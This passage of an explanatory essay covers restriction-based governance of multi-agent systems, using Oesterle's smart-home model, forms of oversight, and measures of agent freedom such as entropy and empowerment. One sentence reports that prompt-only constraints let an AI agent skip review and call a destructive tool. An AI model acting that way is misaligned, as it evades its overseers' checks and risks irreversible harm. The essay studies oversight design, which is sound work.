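# Freedom and control in governing autonomous agents: what restriction achieves and what it costs

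## Agents, rules and the system objective

Governing autonomous agents means limiting what independent decision-makers may do so that the system they share reaches a goal it might not reach if each of them chose freely. Traffic authorities close roads, stock exchanges halt trading, and companies that run AI agents (programs that read files, send messages or execute code on their own) withhold some tools from them or require a person's consent before certain steps. But a restricted agent can also discover less, adapt less and get less done, and how much it loses depends on how tight the limits are. Most mathematical research on this trade-off is in the field of multi-agent systems, where several decision-makers act on the same surroundings.

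An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action in pursuit of a goal. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Mannheim, *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) counts both people and machines as agents. His theory applies regardless of how an agent chooses, as long as it can take actions that change something.

### A home with seven switches

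One of Oesterle's examples is a smart home described completely by seven variables with two values each: day or night, occupied or empty, window open or closed, blinds open or closed, heating on or off, lights on or off, and alarm on or off. A state is one setting of all seven, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible states. Several agents act on the home. The example doesn't specify whether they are residents using switches or programs managing energy and security. Each agent has private preferences about the state of the home.

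At each step, an agent can flip one of five variables (window, blinds, heating, lights, alarm) or do nothing, so its action set, the list of everything it could do if nothing were forbidden, has six members. It cannot change the time of day or whether anyone is at home. Three agents choosing at once can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The home responds to the combination as a whole, so no agent can be sure what its own action will lead to. For example, if two agents flip the blinds in the same step, the blinds move only once.

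An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Formally, a policy is a function that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. Agents may revise their policies as they learn, and outsiders see only the resulting behaviour.

The governor is the person, institution or program that may limit what the agents do, and the system objective is its goal for the system as a whole. In the home, the governor wants the heating off while the window is open, a rule that a quarter of the 128 states break. Oesterle turns the objective into a number by giving acceptable states the value 0 and unacceptable ones −1, and the governor tries to keep the expected value as close to 0 as it can. He also describes a more demanding version, in which the alarm must be on and the lights off whenever the house is empty. The objective need not match what any agent wants. Researchers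 often use social welfare, the combined well-being of all agents, but a rule about heating or the stability of prices on an exchange works equally well.

The governor has a single tool, restriction. For each agent it picks out a part of the action set, written R ⊆ A, and the agent's policy must then give probability zero to every action outside R. How the home responds to a given combination of actions is beyond the governor's power. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, compares that response to the laws of nature and the governor to a legislature. (Pernpeintner and Oesterle are the same person, who changed his surname between papers.)

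### One round, step by step

Suppose someone is at home, the window is open, the heating is off and the lights are on. Without restrictions, agent 1 would switch on the heating, agent 2 would switch off the lights and agent 3 would flip the blinds. This would leave a heated room with an open window, which the governor is meant to prevent.

With a governor in place, the round runs as follows.

1. The governor looks at the state and announces the allowed actions. Agents 2 and 3 may do anything; agent 1 may do anything except touch the heating.
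2. All three agents choose at the same moment, each from its own allowed set. Agent 1 closes the window instead.
3. The home changes. The window is now closed, the heating and the lights are off, and the blinds have moved.
4. The governor records what each agent did in that state and uses the record to refine its next restriction.

In this round, agents 2 and 3 could have switched on the heating themselves. The governor can leave them free only because it predicts from their past behaviour that they will do something else, so it accepts some risk of failure in return for fewer prohibitions. In the opening step of Oesterle's example, the governor has no past behaviour to go on, and agent 1 opens the window while the heating is running. Oesterle concedes that the governor could probably not have prevented this. Agent 1 later used its remaining freedom to close the window. If it wanted a warm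 room, this was a good move, which nobody had to work out on its behalf, because the governor has much less reason to forbid the heating in the next round.

In 2022, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues wrote the same sequence as a program in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, with two further conditions. The allowed set may never be empty, and the governor may not change its rules until every agent has received its permissions for the round. In their version, two agents who observe the same thing at the same time always have the same options. The smart home governor does not guarantee this, as the example of agent 1 shows.

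Oesterle and colleagues also compare three kinds of system, which differ in their degree of restriction, the share of an agent's actions that the governor forbids. In an ungoverned system, the governor forbids nothing, and any cooperation has to arise among the agents themselves. In a fully controlled system, the governor leaves each agent exactly one action in each situation, so the agents decide nothing. A partly governed system falls anywhere between these two.

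The range is wide even in a small example. The smart home governor can allow or forbid each of five actions but may not forbid doing nothing, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible restrictions for one agent and 32,768 for three agents in a single state. Only one of these amounts to full control, and under it every agent must do nothing. If the window were open and the heating on at that point, they would stay that way. A fully controlling governor can normally choose which action to leave, but this one can leave only inaction because inaction is protected.

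### Four kinds of oversight

Restriction is one form of oversight among several, and people who argue about "control" of agents often have different forms in mind.

**Forbidding an action** makes it impossible for the agent to take. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a thesis on the formal analysis of laws and institutions, gives the example of a station barrier that keeps passengers without tickets off the platform. Such a ban needs a physical obstacle or software that the agent cannot get around. Telling the agent to refrain is much weaker. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) criticizes popular toolkits for building teams of AI agents on these grounds, because the constraint is often a sentence in the prompt and nothing stops an agent from skipping review and calling a destructive tool. A control can also influence an agent without forbidding anything. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*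 (2026) applies a governor to agents that read files and list directories to answer a question, including one run by a language model. The governor can block a step that repeats a failed assumption, or just make inspection more likely.

**Requiring approval** leaves the action available but makes the agent wait while a person or another program approves or refuses its proposal. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that control physical machines, puts such a check between what the agent intends and what the machine does. The governor no longer has to foresee every situation, because it can judge each case as it arises, but this causes delay and takes up the approver's attention. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) expresses the judgement as a function that takes the agent's steps so far and the proposed next one and returns the probability of a violation, so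 the same action can be approved or refused depending on the steps before it.

**Watching and interrupting** lets an action begin without permission. The governor monitors what happens and steps in if something looks wrong. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* includes interruption and rollback (a return to an earlier condition) alongside human approval. In the smart home, such a governor would let the heating come on, then switch it off after noticing the open window. The heating would break the rule for a while, which hardly matters here but would matter a great deal if nobody could undo the action.

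**Charging or rewarding** leaves every action available but changes its consequences. King's railway can do without the barrier if it fines passengers who travel without a ticket and removes those who refuse to pay. Oesterle doubts that this works on agents the governor does not know. The governor has to assume that agents respond to the same reward or fine in roughly the same way, and that it can keep increasing rewards or fines until behaviour changes. If one agent is used to rewards between 0 and 10 and another to rewards between 100 and 1,000, a fine that is severe for the first will barely affect the second. Agents that understand the scheme can also exploit it.

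King, unlike Oesterle, opposes hard bans because they hold even in an emergency, when a driver may have good reason to exceed the speed limit. His framework relies on rules that agents can break if they accept a penalty, so it needs agents who care about penalties. Oesterle's approach needs a governor with real power over the platform, which he considers realistic where the agents are programs that act by exchanging messages with it. Oesterle's assumption seems safer for a program running on somebody's server, and King's for people on a public road.

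### Why freedom might be worth keeping

A governor that prescribed every action could keep the heating off beside an open window indefinitely. Oesterle gives three practical reasons to want less control than that, even if only the system objective counts. The reasons apply under different conditions, and at that point he supports them with arguments rather than experiments.

A governor that wants the agents to do well but does not know what they want cannot make their choices for them. Watching them is of limited help, because an action may reflect what an agent expects its rivals to do, as Pernpeintner points out, or be a concession to a stronger rival or an attempt to mislead. In Oesterle's example, one of two agents tries action 1 and then switches to action 0, while the system stays in the same state. That agent may have wanted the system to stay there and correctly anticipated the other's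 move, but the observations also fit an agent that wanted a change, failed and tried something else.

This argument is weaker when the objective doesn't include the agents' wishes. The heating rule doesn't, and a governor that cared only about that rule could satisfy it by keeping the window shut permanently. Not knowing what the residents want becomes harmful when the rule is a proxy for something broader that they do care about, such as a comfortable home at an affordable cost. Most real objectives are probably proxies of this kind.

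Agents may also leave a market that forbids most of what they came to do. Oesterle and colleagues write that a stock exchange's regulator must provide both stability, so that prices do not suddenly collapse, and opportunity, so that investors can still profit from their own complicated strategies. How much this matters depends on whether agents can go elsewhere, as traders can, or stay until their owner removes them, as a heating program does.

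The remaining practical reason is that many agents working in parallel can solve problems that a single planner cannot. Three agents in the smart home have 216 combinations of actions in each state, but ten would have about 60 million, and a governor would have to search among them to dictate the best one. Agents that each handle their own part avoid that search. But they find actions that suit them individually, and these can be bad for the system, which is why it has a governor. The argument therefore supports leaving agents some freedom, but not complete freedom.

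Oesterle therefore adopts the working principle that, among restrictions that serve the objective equally well, the governor should choose one that forbids as little as possible. Freedom only breaks ties between such restrictions and never outweighs the objective. A least restriction is one that meets the objective but would no longer meet it if the governor dropped any single prohibition.

Oesterle separates the moral reason for freedom from the practical ones. When the agents are people, someone has to justify both the governor's right to interfere with them and the severity of the interference. Showing that control does not reduce performance would answer every practical argument above but not the moral one, since people can have a claim to make their own decisions even where a governor would decide better. The claim also applies to artificial agents because they act for somebody, so blocking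 a trading program also blocks its owner. Oesterle adds that any appeal to the greater good depends on a governor that does not abuse its power and an objective that everyone involved accepts, and a mathematical model cannot establish either.

### Where the formal question came from

Computer scientists began with fixed rules, such as the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 1995, which a designer sets before the agents start. According to Oesterle, fixed rules can bind agents so tightly that no autonomy remains, or fail as soon as an agent finds a strategy the designer did not foresee. Later researchers let rules adapt while the system was running, but mostly did this with rules that agents can break.

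Oesterle's doctoral plan of 2020, set out by Pernpeintner in *Achieving Emergent Governance in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, was to leave the agents' behaviour unrestricted and respond to it by changing their environment. The 2021 paper took almost the reverse approach. It treated the environment as fixed and had the governor restrict the agents' action sets, learning its restrictions purely from the actions and changes of state that it observed. The 2022 paper did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The 2024 thesis combined these approaches in one general model. Oesterle writes that, before the work he began publishing in 2021, he knew of no attempt to reshape action sets to align the outcome of self-interested choices with what is best for the whole system. His model covers bans that the governor announces before the agents choose, but not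 approval or interruption, which come after an agent has chosen.

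## Measuring how free an agent is

A ban that the governor announces in advance leaves a definite list of allowed actions, so the obvious way to measure it is to count them. For one agent in one situation, Oesterle defines the degree of restriction as

r = 1 − |R| / |A|

where |A| is the number of actions in the agent's action set and |R| is the number that the governor leaves allowed. For several agents he takes the mean of their individual degrees. In the smart home round described earlier, agent 1 may not touch the heating and the other two may do anything. Their degrees are 1/6, 0 and 0, which gives 1/18, or about 0.06, for the system. If the governor forbade the heating to all three, the result would be 1/6.

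The degree of restriction cannot reach 1, because the governor has to leave each agent at least one action. With k actions, the highest possible value is (k − 1)/k, which is 5/6 in the smart home. This makes it hard to compare systems with different numbers of actions. At a degree of 2/3, an agent with three actions has no choice left, whereas an agent with nine can still choose among three. Dividing by the maximum would give full control a value of 1 in every system, but Oesterle reports the undivided value.

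The degree of restriction also describes a single moment. A governor may forbid many actions in one state and none in the next, so a figure for a whole day or simulation has to be an average, and averages make rare but severe restrictions look mild. If a governor forbids five of an agent's six actions in one step out of a hundred, and none in the other steps, the average degree is below 0.01.

### Counting combinations instead

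In 2021, Pernpeintner instead calculated the share of all possible combinations of the agents' actions that the governor had ruled out. If the governor forbids each of the three agents in the smart home one of its six actions, 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 of the 216 combinations remain, so the joint degree is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 0.42. The average version gives 1/6 for the same restriction. With ten agents, the average would still be 1/6, but the joint degree would be about 0.84. Degrees from the 2021 paper and the thesis are therefore not comparable, even though both use the smart home.

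The joint version is better for predicting the home's next state, because the home responds to combinations of actions. The average is a closer measure of an agent's own loss of options, but it hides how the governor has spread the prohibitions. Forbidding three actions to agent 1 and none to the others also gives an average of 1/6. The joint degree then rises to 0.5, but only the agents' individual degrees show clearly that agent 1 has lost half of its options and the others none.

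### Continuous ranges and impossible actions

When actions are settings on a continuous scale, they can't be counted, so Oesterle uses length instead. The degree of restriction is 1 minus the total length of the allowed intervals divided by the length of the whole range. If a thermostat runs from 15 to 25 degrees and the governor forbids everything above 22, the degree of restriction is 3/10. The range has to be finite because the formula divides by its length.

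How much freedom a restriction removes depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose drivers can cover a 100-kilometre road at any speed from 50 to 100 km/h, and the governor forbids speeds above 75. This removes half the range of speeds but only a third of the range of journey times, because the trip could take from 60 to 120 minutes before and now takes at least 80. Oesterle asks only for a "suitable measure" and does not specify one. Economists who study freedom of choice have not settled the question either. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, consider options that vary continuously and derive different types of ranking from different sets of axioms.

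Another correction excludes actions that were already impossible. If the heating and the blinds have lost power, an agent in the smart home can take only four of its six actions. Oesterle recommends dividing by the number of feasible actions instead. Forbidding the alarm then gives 1/4 rather than 1/6, and forbidding the heating gives 0, because the agent could not have used it anyway.

This is sensible, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever draws up the list of feasible actions. One company might never install a tool for deleting files, while another installs the tool and forbids its agents to use it. Agents at both companies can do the same things, but only the second company would report a restriction. The degree measures interference by the governor, so an agent with two feasible actions, both allowed, has a degree of 0 although it can do very little. The economic theory of freedom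 rankings has the opposite gap. In the lecture slides *Freedom*, Ryan (2012) takes the list of options as given and notes that this ignores "negative freedoms", which philosophers usually understand as freedom from interference by others.

### What the system gains

The other side of the trade-off is the system objective. Oesterle measures it by relative improvement:

Δ = (governed result − ungoverned result) / |ungoverned result|

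In the formal definition, both results are values at an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Several equilibria may exist, and the governor cannot decide which one the agents settle into, so Oesterle uses the worst. In one market example, restricting 25% of the range brings an improvement of 12.5%.

The percentage depends heavily on the ungoverned result. Suppose the home breaks the heating rule in 25% of steps without a governor and in 5% with one. If an acceptable state scores 0 and an unacceptable one −1, as in the smart home, the average rises from −0.25 to −0.05, an improvement of 80%. If acceptable states score 1 and unacceptable ones 0, the average rises from 0.75 to 0.95, an improvement of only 27%, even though the home behaves identically. The percentage changes because the zero point has moved; multiplying all scores by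 ten would not affect it. If the ungoverned result is 0, the percentage is undefined.

One remedy is to report what share of the gap between the ungoverned result and the best possible result the governor has closed. That share is 80% under either scoring. But this requires knowing the best possible result, and in a large system probably nobody does.

The measured effect of a governor also depends on which ungoverned agents it is compared with. In his smart home simulations, Oesterle generated the agents' behaviour at random, and they broke the rule about a quarter of the time because a quarter of the states break it. Residents who pay for their own heating would presumably break it less often, leaving the governor less to improve. A simulation can run both with and without a governor, but in a real system only one of the two happens, and the other has to be estimated.

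Oesterle plots relative improvement against the degree of restriction. Improvement is zero by definition when there is no restriction and greatest at the maximum degree, provided that the governor knows which actions to prescribe, but it need not rise steadily in between. How far to restrict an agent depends on how much improvement would justify a given loss of freedom, which Oesterle treats as partly an ethical judgement. Weighing the two this way assumes that any tenth of an agent's actions is worth about as much as any other tenth, which is often false.

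### Where counting goes wrong

For example, on an evening when the window is open, the heating is off and the lights are on, a single agent in the home has five actions: do nothing, close the window with the wall switch, close the window from a phone, turn on the heating, or turn off the lights. If the governor forbids the phone control, the degree of restriction is 0.2, but the agent can still bring about everything it could before.

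Worthless options distort the count in the other direction. If fifteen buttons that have no effect are added, forbidding the agent to turn off the lights gives a degree of 1/20 instead of 1/5. A designer could add such options to make a strict regime look liberal.

The most serious failure of counting actions is that it can miss the loss of a vital option. If the governor forbids a trading program with fifty kinds of order from using the only one that closes a position, the program loses just 2% of its actions but may be stuck with a growing loss. A governor that tried to keep the number of prohibitions low would have no particular reason to avoid this one.

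### The case for counting, and Sen's objection

Counting nevertheless has a formal justification. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that if a ranking of sets of options by freedom of choice satisfies three plausible axioms, it must rank them by the number of options they contain. Applied to the smart home, the axioms are as follows.

- **No choice:** all sets with a single option offer the same freedom. An agent that can only turn off the lights is exactly as free as one that can only turn on the heating.
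- **Monotonicity:** two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof starts with the no-choice axiom, under which {lights} and {heating} tie. Independence means that adding the blinds to both sets preserves the tie, so {lights, blinds} ties with {heating, blinds}. Swapping one option at a time this way shows that any two pairs tie, then any two sets of three, and so on. Monotonicity ranks a pair above a single option, and adding further options to both sides extends this to larger sets. So sets of equal size always tie, and a larger set always ranks above a smaller one.

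Each failure of counting comes from an axiom. The wall switch alone ties with the lights alone, and under independence, adding the phone control to both should preserve the tie. But {wall switch, phone} can only close the window, while {lights, phone} offers two different results. Independence is therefore wrong when options resemble each other. Monotonicity fails for the same reason, since the phone adds nothing to the wall switch. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle "naive", so their theorem is as much a reason to question the axioms as to count options.

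In the early 1990s the economist Amartya Sen objected that freedom depends on the value of the options as well as their number. Someone who must choose among three alternatives she considers terrible has less freedom than someone with three she considers excellent. The objection applies in particular to the no-choice axiom, which says that all situations with only one option offer the same freedom. If being forced to do something awful and being forced to do something pleasant differ in freedom, the axiom is false and the proof fails.

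The simplest way to take value into account, which economists call indirect utility, is to rank a set of options by its best one. This works well for the trading program, because losing the vital order lowers the best available result. But it ignores every other option, so if the governor removed everything except the agent's favourite action, the agent would count as no less free. That can't be right if freedom has any value apart from its results. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, therefore examines combinations of counting and indirect utility. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, also use both preferences and freedom of choice, and their rankings may leave some pairs of sets unranked. That seems reasonable, because when one set has more options and another has a better one, there may be no fact about which offers more freedom.

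Sen's objection convincingly describes what an agent loses, but a governor who does not know the agents' goals, as in Oesterle's model, cannot apply it. Counting actions requires only a list of them.

The governor also has reason to rank sets of actions differently from the agent. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys rankings of option sets alongside rankings for choice under complete uncertainty, where a set contains outcomes that might occur. The agent chooses among its allowed actions, but to the governor they are outcomes that might occur. Monotonicity is therefore attractive for the agent and quite unattractive for the governor, who gains nothing from one more way for the heating to come on.

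### Entropy, empowerment and lost value

We can compare three alternatives to counting using the room with five actions. Suppose the agent wants the window closed on half of all evenings, the lights off on a quarter, and everything left alone on the remaining quarter. Getting what it wants is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0. It always uses the wall switch for the window, and it does nothing if the governor has forbidden what it wants.

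**Entropy** measures how varied the agent's choices are. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy is H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), in bits. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely.

**Empowerment**, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much the agent's actions can determine later states. Imagine that the agent wants to send a message to somebody who sees only the room afterwards. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that it could send by its choice of action:

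E = max I(A; S′)

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the later state, or how much can be learned about the action from the state. The maximum is taken over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. An agent whose actions change nothing has 0 bits, and one that can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits.

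**Lost value** is the difference between what the agent obtains without restrictions and what it obtains with them.

| What the governor forbids | Degree of restriction | Entropy (bits) | Empowerment over one step (bits) | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Phone control of the window | 0.2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Turning on the heating | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Turning off the lights | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.25 |
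| Both ways of closing the window | 0.4 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the wall switch | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The degree of restriction is the same for the phone, the heating and the lights, but the agent's losses differ. It loses nothing when the phone is restricted, an option it doesn't use when the heating is restricted, and something it wants on a quarter of evenings when the lights are restricted.

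Entropy is easy to estimate, because the governor records the agents' actions anyway. But it describes an agent's habits, so an agent that closes the window every evening has an entropy of 0 even if nobody restricts it. If the governor then forbade both window controls and the agent picked at random among its three remaining actions, the entropy would rise to 1.58 bits. By this measure, the ban would have made the agent freer. Entropy is better suited to measuring how predictable an agent is.

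Empowerment avoids this because it depends on what the agent could do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the choices that would send the most information need not be the ones the agent makes. Empowerment also handles duplicate actions well. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent has 100 actions, and all but one have the same effect. If all 100 are equally likely, the mutual information is close to zero because the agent rarely takes the unusual action. Empowerment is 1 bit, the correct value for two real choices. When each action has only one possible result, as in the room, empowerment depends only on the number of different states the agent can reach.

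Unlike a count of actions, empowerment also falls when actions become unreliable. Suppose an agent can only do nothing or turn off the lights, and the switch fails half of the time. The agent still has two actions, but its empowerment over one step drops from 1 bit to about 0.32, because the lights can now stay on whichever action it chose. Requiring approval to turn off the lights would have the same effect if the approver refused half of all requests at random. The degree of restriction would still be 0, because the governor has not forbidden anything.

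The number of steps also matters. In the original smart home, an agent acting alone can reach 6 states in one step, 16 in two, and all 32 settings of the five switches (5 bits) in five. If the governor forbids it to touch the heating, it can reach 5 states in one step but only 16 (4 bits) in the long run. The degree of restriction is 1/6 however many steps are counted, but the governor has halved the number of states the agent can eventually reach. The difference would be greater if the governor banned an action that makes many others possible, such as logging in to a system.

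Klyubin and his colleagues assumed that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets the agent react to what it observes along the way, so it could press a faulty switch again if the first press fails. This version never gives a lower value than the original. The paper applies it to a person who shares an environment with a robot, and treats the robot's behaviour as part of the person's surroundings.

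Measuring an agent's freedom is harder when several agents keep adapting to each other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula for empowerment does not extend directly to interacting agents. In the smart home, if another agent always flips the blinds, agent 1 cannot affect them, because they move once whether or not it flips them too. This lowers agent 1's empowerment even though no governor has forbidden anything.

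Empowerment has two other practical limits. It counts only influence the agent can perceive, which *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes as a combination of controllability and observability. An agent that could switch off the alarm but couldn't tell whether it was on would get no credit for that ability. Calculating empowerment also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged the standard algorithm too slow for robots in operation, and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) still described true empowerment as an ideal that researchers often have to approximate.

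Empowerment also does not answer Sen's objection. In the table, forbidding the heating reduces empowerment as much as forbidding both ways of closing the window, although the agent never wants the heating and wants the window closed on half of all evenings. Lost value reflects this difference, since it is 0 for the heating and 0.50 for the window. To calculate lost value, however, the governor must know what the agents want, and to add it up across agents, the governor must assume that their gains and losses are comparable. Agents could also exaggerate their losses to avoid a ban. With several agents, lost value can even be negative, because a ban that applies to everyone sometimes leaves everyone better off.

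Lost value also doesn't show whether the agent still has decisions to make, which counting does. Removing both window controls and removing everything except the wall switch each give a lost value of 0.50, but the agent still makes decisions in the first case and makes none in the second. That difference matters to anyone who thinks people have a claim to decide for themselves, though not to someone who cares only about results, so lost value needs to be reported with a count or an empowerment figure.

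### Measuring the agent itself

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring the agency of AI agents built on large language models, rather than their list of actions. It divides agency into preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and treats all three as separate from intelligence. The proposed method, representation engineering, reads and adjusts patterns inside the model. Regulators could then require tests and limit agency in particular fields, and insurers could use the scores to price risk.

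Such a score can vary independently of the degree of restriction. A program that pursues its goal stubbornly but can only read files has high agency and few options, while a compliant program with access to a whole computer has low agency and many options. A governor worried about an agent looking for ways around a ban would want to know both. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and Oesterle's governor sees only behaviour. A company could apply it to its own agents more easily than a marketplace could to its customers' agents.

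| Measure | What one must know | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of restriction, averaged over agents | Each agent's possible and allowed actions | How many actions the governor has forbidden | Duplicates, the value of options, unequal treatment of agents, approval gates |
| Joint degree of restriction | The same | How far the governor has narrowed the agents' combined choices | Duplicates and value; it also rises with the number of agents |
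| Entropy of choices | A record of behaviour | How varied and unpredictable the agent is | Options the agent has but does not use |
| Empowerment | How actions change the surroundings, and what the agent can perceive | Duplicates, unreliable actions, states that a ban puts out of reach | Whether the agent wants those states |
| Lost value | What the agent wants and how it would act | The loss of options that matter to the agent | Any worth that choosing has apart from its results |
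| Agency score for AI agents | The inside of the model | How independently and persistently the agent pursues goals | What the agent is able and allowed to do |
| Relative improvement | Results with and without a governor | Progress on the system objective | Costs to the agents that are not part of the objective |

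## What happens when only one action is allowed

Oesterle remarks in passing that full control results in a "fully deterministic trajectory", which means that from a given start the system can run through only one sequence of states. The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

1. In every situation, the governor leaves each agent exactly one action.
2. The governor's rule is a fixed function of the situation, so the same situation always brings the same orders.
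3. Every agent takes the action that the governor has left.
4. The environment responds in a fixed way, so the same situation and the same actions always produce the same next situation.

Write s for the current state of the system and a\*(s) for the combination of actions that the governor orders in that state. The agents comply, and the environment turns the state and the actions into the next state through a fixed function δ:

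next state = δ(s, a\*(s))

The right-hand side depends only on s, so the starting state determines every later state. The formula doesn't include what the agents want. The smart home has 128 possible states, so some state must recur within 128 steps, and from then on the home repeats the same loop forever.

Oesterle uses "deterministic" more narrowly in his formal definitions, where it means only that the environment responds in a fixed way, so agents may still choose at random.

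### When a premise fails

In a real home, people come and go, which Oesterle's example leaves out for simplicity. With this included, a governor that dictates every switch still can't predict with certainty whether anyone will be home this evening. If the residents may be in or out at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, even though the agents never have a choice.

A governor that keeps learning can also give different orders in the same situation. If the window is open and the heating is on, on Monday it might order an agent to close the window, and on Friday, after revising its rule, to turn off the heating. Oesterle concedes that restrictions learned by trial and error can change unpredictably. The orders would still be deterministic if we counted the governor's memory as part of the situation and it learned without random experiments, but somebody who could see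 only the switches couldn't predict them. Full control also gives the governor less to learn from. It can find out how the home responds to its orders, but the agents' actions only repeat those orders, so it can't learn from them what the agents would otherwise have done.

Disobedience can't occur in Oesterle's model, but he acknowledges that assuming compliance only moves the problem elsewhere, and that a real scheme needs a process of escalation that ends in physical force. Even rare lapses add up. If three agents each independently follow orders 99% of the time, the chance that all of them do so for 100 steps is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Software can prevent lapses by replacing any invalid choice with a valid one before it takes effect, though a person's choice is harder to override. When only one action is allowed, the replacement is obvious.

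Whether an agent has only one action also depends on how finely we describe its actions. Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent built on a language model, with four tools: looking up an account, issuing a refund, granting a credit and passing the case to a person. If the company allows only refunds, the degree of restriction is 3/4, the maximum for four actions. But the agent still writes the refund tool's input, so it may still choose the amount and what to tell the customer.

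*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, calculates how many different sequences of text are possible. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens at each position, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish that a refund tool would reject, so this number greatly overstates the agent's useful choices. Still, the company would also have to fix the amount and the message before the agent had only one action. If the only remaining tool could run any command on a computer, the degree of restriction would still be 3/4, but the agent would hardly be restricted.

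### Predictable, controlled and safe

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a deterministic course of events isn't evidence of control. In one set of Oesterle's smart home simulations, each agent's randomly generated policy assigns one fixed action to each state. Because the home also responds in a fixed way, the starting state determines everything that follows, even without a governor. These ungoverned homes still break the heating rule about a quarter of the time.

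Someone watching such a home could easily conclude that a strict governor was running it. They could test this only by changing the governor's rule. If a governor controlled the agents, their behaviour would change with the rule, while agents with fixed habits and no governor would carry on as before.

Control does not guarantee a good result either. The following examples have a single agent, and "safe" means only that the home meets the heating rule.

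| Situation | Predictable | Controlled | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governor; the agent acts at random | No | No | No |
| No governor; the agent habitually closes the window before heating | Yes | No | Yes |
| The window is open and the heating on; the governor allows only inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same start; the governor draws lots between closing the window and turning off the heating, then allows only inaction | No | Yes | Yes, after the first step |

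In the home that starts with the heating on beside an open window, the only action allowed is to do nothing. This home breaks the rule at every step, even though nothing about it is uncertain.

"Predictable" here means predictable to someone who knows the agents' policies, the governor's rule and the starting state. A deterministic system can still surprise anyone who lacks that knowledge.

### The trade-off curve

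Oesterle's curve of relative improvement against the degree of restriction starts at zero and reaches its maximum at full control, provided the governor can identify the best actions. In that case, looser rules cannot do better, because the governor could order any combination of actions the agents would choose under them, or a better one if it exists.

This reasoning also assumes the governor can impose the action it has identified. The smart home governor can't, because the only action it can leave available is inaction. The quarter of starting states that break the heating rule therefore keep breaking it, and the average score is −0.25. Ungoverned agents with random policies get the same score, so the governor's relative improvement at the highest degree of restriction is 0.

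A governor that must apply the same restriction to everyone has a similar difficulty. Suppose 100 drivers can choose between two roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has cars. Left alone, the drivers should settle at about 50 on each road and take 50 minutes. If the governor restricts everyone to the same road, they all take 100 minutes. Full control does no harm if the governor can send drivers to different roads, but then it has to justify treating them differently. Oesterle suggests drawing lots, which gives every driver the same chances. The governor's orders would then be random, so traffic would no longer be deterministic even though no driver had a choice.

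The curve can dip between its two ends because, as Oesterle notes, forbidding one action may change nothing or may completely change what the agents do. Suppose the window is open and the heating is on, and an agent would most like to flip the blinds, then the window, the lights, the alarm and the heating, and would least like to do nothing. The governor doesn't know this order and happens to forbid the agent's favourite remaining action each time.

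| Actions forbidden | What the agent does | Is the heating rule kept? | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flips the blinds | No | 0% |
| Blinds | Closes the window | Yes | 100% |
| Blinds, window | Flips the lights | No | 0% |
| Blinds, window, lights | Flips the alarm | No | 0% |
| Blinds, window, lights, alarm | Turns off the heating | Yes | 100% |
| All except inaction | Nothing | No | 0% |

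A governor that saw the rule broken after two prohibitions might reasonably conclude that it had been too lenient, even though it had already restricted too much. The results in the table depend on which actions the governor forbids, not just how many. Forbidding the blinds and the alarm together, for example, would have kept the improvement at 100%. The curve therefore has a single value at each degree only if we also specify how the governor picks the actions to forbid.

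Oesterle chooses a point on the curve using a straight line whose slope is the exchange rate between restriction and improvement. Suppose a degree of restriction of 0.2 brings a 40% improvement, 0.5 brings 70% and 0.8 brings 80%. A governor that wants at least half a percentage point of improvement for each percentage point of restriction should stop at 0.5, because going to 0.8 adds 30 points of restriction for only 10 of improvement. If it wants at least one and a half points of improvement for each point, it should stop at 0.2. On a curve with dips, the governor has to compare all the points, since a loss may come just before a larger gain.

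### One planner instead of many agents

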